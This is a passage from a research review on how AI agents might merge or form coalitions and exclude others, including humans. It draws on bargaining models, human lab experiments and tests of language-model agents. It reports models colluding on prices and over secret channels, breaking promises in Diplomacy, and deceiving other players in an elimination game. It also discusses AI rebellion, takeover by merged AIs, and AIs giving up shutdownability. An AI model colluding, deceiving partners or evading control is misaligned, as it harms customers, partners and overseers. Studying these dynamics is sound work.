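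*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. The promise stays stable without depending on human kindness, because anyone planning to loot a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, and those who join in set a precedent that may make them the next target. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi makes the related argument that AIs will be more reluctant to undermine property rights if they have such rights themselves.

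In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied to Hanson that AIs able to merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so they have no reason to maintain a law that also happens to protect people. Merging also removes both of the stabilising forces above, since a single successor has no members who might report a plot or fear being next.

Hanson's argument is stronger if merging is slow or incomplete. Two or more blocs that couldn't verify a final merger would still need rules between them, and people might keep their property under those rules. But powerful groups don't always extend the rules they make among themselves to weaker ones. European governments, for example, used treaties to settle their rival claims in Africa without asking the Africans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns about a similar division between humans and AIs,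 because AIs that loot only humans can treat the looting as a special case and feel safe from one another. The essay recommends the same laws for everyone, many different kinds of robots, and plenty of trade and friendship between humans and robots.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when people would pass what amounts to the starting-point test. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of the total to be as well off as before. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people, and that sustaining the human labour and institutions it relies on takes less than a tenth of the total. Then, if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its productivity without people, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. If the AI needs nothing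 from people, they can stay better off than before only if they are able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI improves. An agreement could then be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

This model mostly treats AI as a single bargaining party, which is what AIs would become if they all merged. Separate AIs that need human labour or permission would have to compete for it. Fusion would end that competition and weaken people's position even while they were still needed, as the merger of two users weakened the owner of a resource. Mohseni also cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

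An AI that shares people's goals might represent them in a merger. But Dai points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. No partner would want a successor that outsiders could switch off. People may therefore have to choose between keeping control of their AI, which leaves it outside the merger, and giving up control to secure a permanent weight that they can't later correct.

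### Copies, speed and newcomers

Most of the models in earlier sections start with a fixed list of agents, but AIs can change the list. If three agents must all agree and A makes a copy of itself whose consent is also required, A's goal gets a share of 1/2 instead of 1/3. This reverses the joint-bargaining paradox, and the other agents would have good reason not to count copies as separate parties.

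Copying can backfire if it makes an agent stronger. In the fusion example, suppose A runs more copies and doubles its power from 3 to 6. B and C, which together hold 9 of the 15 units, are now the weakest pair with a majority, so they fuse and exclude A.

Copying may also erode the terms given to a late joiner. Mohseni shows that when AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, AIs stay aligned with people only while something reliably penalises misaligned variants. The same reasoning applies to a promise to C. Suppose a successor devotes 2/15 of its resources to C's goal in each round and reinvests the rest. After ten rounds, a variant that drops C's goal and reinvests everything will be about four times as large as one that keeps the promise. C's weight is safe only if the successor can copy itself exactly or stop such variants from spreading.

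Newly trained agents can also arrive at any time. If A and B have fused and hold 7 units of power, a newcomer with 6 has to accept their terms, while a newcomer with 8 could expel them. An early coalition that controls the training of new agents can prevent such a stronger rival from arriving. It can also train a substitute for any outsider it still needs.

Agents that can inspect each other quickly, perhaps because they have similar designs or simple goals, could merge while others are still checking, leaving the others to join late. One respondent in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* says AIs with simple values have this advantage and calls it bad news for AI risk. Human values are complicated, so an AI that represents them faithfully might be among the last to find a partner.

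### Early deals and collusion

Some recent work recommends making deals before anyone knows who will be strongest. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers two great powers with an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better with a deal that guarantees each 5,000. An equal split remains acceptable to both as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. On average, the gain from a deal shrinks as they wait and learn more.

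Forethought suggests that the two powers could enforce such a deal by jointly building an AI-controlled military or gradually merging their functions. They could also renegotiate in stages, but each side might then race to strengthen its position before the current terms expire.

A two-party deal of this kind can hurt a third party. Suppose three equal powers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and each values that gamble at about 22 guaranteed units. If A and B join forces and their combined chance rises from 2/3 to 0.9, C's gamble is worth only 2.5 units, which becomes its fallback in any later talks. An early deal among all three would avoid this, but A and B may prefer to sign first.

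Developers could also make deals with AIs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a misaligned AI that dislikes risk would often accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that might fail. For example, if an AI values resources by their square root, a 50% chance of 100 is worth the same to it as a certain 25. If two such AIs could merge, raise their chance of success to 90% and share the 100 equally, each would want about 40 to stay loyal, rather than 25.

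If the developer can approach the AIs separately, it may not have to pay that much. If the first AI refuses 25, the developer can pay the second 40 to stay out of a merger, and the first can then only rebel alone, which is worth 25. The first AI may as well accept 25, and then the second may as well do the same. This is divide and conquer again, and the AIs can prevent it by merging before the offers arrive.

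Better tools for making commitments would help with all of these deals. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can also enable extortion. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents may cooperate at the expense of those outside the coalition, including humans who are less able to use the same tools.

Current AI agents already form looser coalitions. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. As in the earlier cartel market, a seller that stayed out could have benefited, while customers paid more. *Colosseum* (2026) gave teams of language-model agents secret channels in tasks where they were supposed to cooperate with everyone. Most of the models showed a tendency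 to collude, but agents often planned to collude in their messages and then didn't carry out the plan. Members of these coalitions could still change their minds after agreeing, but a fused successor would not have that gap between agreeing and acting.

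## What experiments with people and AI agents have found

The models in this field mostly assume patient, selfish agents who calculate correctly. People often behave differently, and language models may too. Economists have tested several of the models' predictions on people in laboratories. Far fewer tests have used AI agents, and most of those don't measure the terms a late joiner gets.

### Fair shares for partners, nothing for the third

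In an experiment by Okada and Riedl (2005), *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, one person in each group of three chose a coalition and made its members a take-it-or-leave-it offer. All three people together always produced the most. According to the 1999 working version, a pair produced 6.7 to 30 per cent less, and the person left out got nothing. If all three could produce 100, a pair could produce 70 to 93.3. An equal share was then worth 35 to 46.7 in a pair, compared with 33.3 in the group of three.

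A large majority of proposers chose a pair, although if everyone were selfish, the proposer would invite both of the others, pay them almost nothing and keep nearly 100. Between one sixth and almost one third of all participants were excluded, depending on what a pair could produce. Since a pair leaves out one person in three, between about half and nearly all of the groups excluded someone.

Okada and Riedl attribute this to a mixture of selfishness and reciprocity. People turn down offers they consider unfair, even when they lose by doing so, and proposers expect them to. Suppose a pair can produce 80 and each responder rejects anything below 30. A proposer who invites one person keeps 50, and a proposer who invites both keeps 40, because the third person adds 20 but must be given 30. If responders would accept 1, the proposer would keep 79 with one partner and 98 with two. The willingness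 to reject unfair offers protects people who receive an offer, but it also makes including them less profitable for the proposer. It didn't protect the person left out, because partners did not punish proposers for excluding someone else. In *When Culture does not matter*, Okada and Riedl compared Austria and Japan and found no significant difference in how people played this kind of game.

An ultimatum gives the proposer unusual power. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) removed that power by letting the bargaining continue after a rejection, with a new proposer drawn at random. Their 108 participants each played 20 games in changing groups of three. In one version, a player left out of a pair got nothing. In the other, everyone got 100 points more whatever happened, so selfish players should have behaved the same way in both.

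| | Outsider gets 0 | Outsider gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of all three together | 300 | 600 |
| Worth of a pair | 260 | 460 |
| Opening proposals that named a pair | 73% | 88% |
| Opening offers to all three that someone rejected | 38% | 65% |
| Games that ended with a pair | 78% | 95% |

The theory predicts a pair in both versions, since two people who split equally get 30 points more each than three who do. When the outsider would get nothing, the groups formed more three-person coalitions than pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common by the second round and their share kept rising. Participants' concern for the third person did not last long. Guaranteeing the outsider 100 points made exclusion more common, perhaps because people felt less guilty about it, as Funaki and colleagues suggest. The outsider still got less than the 200 points that an equal split among three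 would have paid.

Within the pairs, people were fairer than the theory predicts. The theory predicts that the proposer keeps 156 of the 260 points and the partner gets 104, if patient proposers choose partners at random and the draw for a new proposer excludes only the previous one. Equal splits were the most common division, and they became more common with experience. The proposer's advantage over its partner shrank, while the outsider's position got worse.

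Whether people exclude one another depends on the payoffs. In another laboratory game, three people bargained over coalitions and shares without a fixed protocol. They were much more likely to form the grand coalition when the total could be divided so that no pair had a reason to break away, roughly as the theory of final agreements predicts.

### When the person left out can make a better offer

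In those games, a pair's agreement ended the bargaining. *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2016) studied what happens when agreements last only as long as people want them to. Seventy-two participants in Vienna each played 20 games in groups of three. The screen showed every way of dividing 12 points. Each second, if at least two people had selected the same division, all three were paid according to it. Anyone could change their selection at any time, and a game ended after the group had received 360 points, worth 36 euros.

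This is the majority game, played over and over with no binding agreements. By the last ten games, participants spent their time as follows:

| Division of 12 points | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6, 6 and 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal split between two people | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal split among three people | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

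Someone was getting nothing two thirds of the time, up from 46 per cent in the first ten games. But the excluded person could offer one of the partners a better deal. When an equal split between two people broke down, 58 per cent of the changes paired the outsider with one of the former partners. When the two had been sharing unequally, the outsider most often teamed up with the one who was getting less. Tremewan and Vanberg estimate that a person who held 11 of the 12 points would have done slightly better in the long run with 10, because the partner would have been harder to win over.

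Payoffs were often unequal even though people changed partners frequently. All three people got at least a quarter of the points in only 45 per cent of games. In 15 per cent of games, one person got less than a twelfth.

The experiment also bears on the standard assumption that agents use stationary strategies, which ignore most of the past. In the early games, people were less likely to accept a tempting offer if their current partner had passed up similar offers before. After allowing for differences between individuals, each offer the partner had passed up lowered the chance of acceptance by about 6 percentage points. This effect disappeared in the last ten games, so experienced players came closer to the standard assumption. The loyalty seen in the early games was to a partner, which does not help the person outside the partnership.

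Participants can also form a coalition by giving one person control. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) proposed modelling cooperation as a series of acceptances, in which one player lets another act for it. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants could hand their bargaining rights to another player, who then divided the coalition's payoff. That player could gain by keeping a large share, but the game was repeated, so keeping too much could make the others unwilling to cooperate again. Of all the experiments with people, this one comes closest to a merger, but the players gave up their rights only temporarily and could withhold their consent the next time, which an agent that has merged into a successor can't do.

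### Which player gets left out

The players in most of these games were interchangeable, so the experiments show how often exclusion happens but not who is most at risk. When players differ in strength, the strongest is often the one excluded, which psychologists call the strength-is-weakness effect. Earlier studies of the effect had been doubted because they had few participants and weak incentives. In response, *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) confirmed it in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong players claimed larger shares, which made them less attractive as partners. Weak players expected those claims and approached one another from the start.

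This agrees with the fusion example in the previous section, where the two weakest agents merged and excluded the strongest because each got a larger share that way. The people in these experiments applied a norm that those who bring more should get more. This norm led others to leave strong players out of the coalition, so an agent that wants to be included may do better by claiming less than its resources seem to justify.

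Group labels can affect how players treat each other even when they all contribute the same amount. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* reports experiments with groups of three, in which two players had one identity and the third had another. In a game where one person decided the division, majority players gave the minority player less than they gave each other. There was also some evidence that minority players had less bargaining power. A model of interchangeable agents would not capture this, because the players differed only in their labels.

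Berninghaus and colleagues tested whether two players would join forces against a third. Each pair could bargain with the third player separately or form a joint venture and bargain as one. Theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one of the two stood to gain from the venture, but many pairs formed it anyway. Joint bargaining had no significant effect on the pair's own payoffs, but it reduced the third player's. This differs from the joint-bargaining paradox, in which merging weakens the pair and helps the outsider. A merger can therefore leave an outside agent worse off without measurably benefiting its members.

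The theory predicts that agents will try to stay out of a coalition when its spillovers are positive. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports an experiment that supports this prediction. When the rules required members to take full account of one another's benefits, only a few players joined. The members paid for something that also benefited everyone who stayed out, as in the flood-barrier example.

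### Allies after the victory

Models in which a winning coalition turns on its own members predict that allies who expect to fight each other later will put less into the common fight, and that agents who can foresee their own expulsion will refuse to join.

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, tested the first prediction. Two allies fought a single opponent for a prize. If they won, they either split the prize equally or fought each other for it. The study found that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and that allies who expected this fight put less effort into defeating the opponent. The Max Planck Society (2012), in *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, reported that the two allies together spent half as much effort as their opponent.

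An earlier working version by Ke and colleagues reached different conclusions. It describes sessions with 240 students in Munich and a prize of 450 points in the main conditions. Each player chose how many points to spend, and a side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending. In theory, selfish allies should spend 50 points between them if they will share the prize and only 18 if they will have to fight over it. In the last six rounds, allies who would share the prize spent about 148 points and those who would fight over it spent about 134, a difference that was not statistically significant. Former allies then spent 76 per cent of the prize fighting each other, and strangers in the same contest spent 80 per cent. In theory, players in this contest should spend 50 per cent.

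Both versions found that a shared victory didn't make former allies fight each other less. There is weaker evidence that winning together makes them more aggressive, or that the prospect of infighting weakens an alliance. The experimenters assigned the alliances, so nobody could avoid betrayal by refusing to join.

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), Ke, Konrad and Morath gave allies the option of settling peacefully. Allies were more likely to fight if a peaceful settlement would give them unequal shares. Letting them declare beforehand that they would not attack each other made no difference, because the declarations weren't binding. If AI allies merged into a single successor, that would remove this problem for them, but not for anyone they had agreed to attack.

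The second prediction, that agents will refuse to join, comes from Acemoglu and colleagues' expulsion game. In an experiment at the University of Hawaii, 132 students played a version of it for 5 dollars a game. The players in each group had powers of 20, 35 and 45, and any coalition with more than half the power could expel the rest. As with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the stronger member of any pair could then expel the weaker, so all three should stay and divide the money in proportion to their power.

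In the first few games, more than half the groups ended with one player taking everything. All three players stayed in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. The player with 35 proposed a pair with the weakest player 73 per cent of the time. That proposal earned the proposer an average of 2.84 dollars, compared with 1.75 if everyone had stayed. Weak players accepted about half the pairs that stronger players offered them. When the weakest player proposed a pair with the player who had 35 and the proposal passed, the weakest player was expelled 79 per cent of the time.

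Fear of being next therefore protects people only if their potential allies feel it too. Even a farsighted strongest player can lose everything if the weakest player doesn't think ahead. With experience, more of the weak players refused to pair up and proposed that everyone stay. Larger stakes may also help. When the last game was worth 50 dollars, all three players stayed in more than 60 per cent of groups, although the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison with the lower-stakes sessions.

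### Language models choosing their own groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. The agents were 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, two of each. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its group or move, and one agent at a time could switch. An episode counted as stable if, within 30 rounds, it reached a point where no agent preferred another group or being alone.

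Each of six conditions had 400 episodes. Two of these, random assignment and a simple greedy rule, served as baselines that didn't depend on the models' judgement. The main results for the others depended heavily on the prompt:

| How the groups formed | Stable episodes |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28% |
| Models asked directly for a preference | 42% |
| Models asked to reason step by step | 58% |
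| Models told to compare skills, expected results and coordination costs | 73% |

The last three rows have the same models, questions and rules. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency, which is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Consistency rose from 0.64 with the direct question to 0.86 with the most detailed prompt. An agent that keeps changing its answers can prevent a group from settling even if every other agent is content.

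The study measures whether groups last, not how they treat late joiners. Members share a group's value equally by definition, so an early coalition can't admit anyone on worse terms. The stability test also lets an agent move into any group without its members' consent, as under open membership, so a coalition can't exclude anyone either.

The study's reported groups also don't fit its payoff formula. A group's value is the highest score any member has on each of three skills, averaged across the skills, minus a penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents. Each of the six agents would get at least 0.51 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. Agents that followed the formula would all stay alone, yet the study reports stable groups with several members. Its stability figures come from asking the models what they prefer, so they measure how often those stated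 preferences settled, not how often the agents found the groups that gave them the highest payoffs.

The mixed teams answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% for teams built from a single model. The formula may therefore miss good reasons for an agent to join others. A test of exploitation would need to let the models bargain over shares and refuse newcomers, and then compare what the first members and the last one received.

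### Alliances and betrayal in games

Some games do include exclusion and betrayal. One of the oldest is So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. As *So Long Sucker* (2024) describes it, four players each start with chips of their own colour, and the last player left wins. Having more chips doesn't necessarily help, and a player can win with none. Players need allies to survive, but every alliance has to end because only one player can win.

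Researchers first approached such games with reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. Yoram Bachrach, Edward Hughes and their colleagues published work of this kind on teams and alliances in 2020. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan, 2024) used three standard learning methods as baselines for So Long Sucker, where agents first had to learn the rules and basic strategy. A developer has since run 162 games of So Long Sucker between language models to test deception. One person who tried the public version complained that the bots repeated themselves and didn't seem to understand the game, so some apparent betrayals may be mistakes.

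In the board game Diplomacy, set in Europe before the First World War, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win outright. They negotiate, then all issue their orders at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models on the full game and compared their promises with their later moves in eight games per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average, breaking 35 per cent of its promises, and Kimi K2 had the highest, at 51 per cent. The promises the models broke most often were to support another player or to join an attack.

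The timing fits the theory of coalitions that turn on their own members. The models' messages generally showed little aggression at the start, and some models became more aggressive as the game went on. As models became dominant, they increasingly treated every other player as an enemy. A player close to 18 centres needs allies less, and its allies hold some of the centres it still needs. But people who benefit from an early alliance may also have reasons to keep it. In online Diplomacy games between people, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) found that friendships of two seasons ended in betrayal 35 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Pairs that last so long may have been more trustworthy from the beginning, so the lower figure doesn't prove that time builds loyalty.

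The human and AI percentages are not comparable, because the human ones count friendships and the AI ones count promises. The AI figures also depend on another model, which identified the promises in the agents' messages. A model that breaks a promise may have planned to deceive its partner, changed its plan later or lost track of what it said. The partner is harmed in each case, but only planned deception would show that the model formed the alliance to exploit its partner.

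In the *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, language models talk in public and in private, form alliances and vote one another out. According to SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, eight models start each game and a jury picks the winner at the end. The blog post *A Game of Bots* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret while creating a false impression in public to influence another player's vote. The deception was deliberate, but the post's examples come from drawing 100 random messages and asking a language model for the three scariest, so they don't show how often this happens.

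In a similar game for seven AI models, a jury of the players who have been voted out chooses the winner. This changes the incentives, because an agent that betrays its allies has to face them again as voters, whereas agents expelled in Acemoglu and colleagues' model never return. An AI model that does well in such a game may have learned to exclude others without making them resentful, which is a different skill from choosing allies who can't turn on it.

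These games also make betrayal more likely than it would be among agents that could merge. Two Diplomacy players can't both hold the 18 of 34 centres needed to win, and only one model can win the Elimination Game. A merged successor could give weight to both agents' goals, so neither would have to lose. None of the games lets players merge, so allies keep their own armies, chips or votes and can use them against each other. The people also risk at most a few dozen euros, and the models only a place in the rankings. A closer test would let two models replace themselves with a single player that pursues a compromise between their goals, and then have it bargain with a third model over resources that all three can use.
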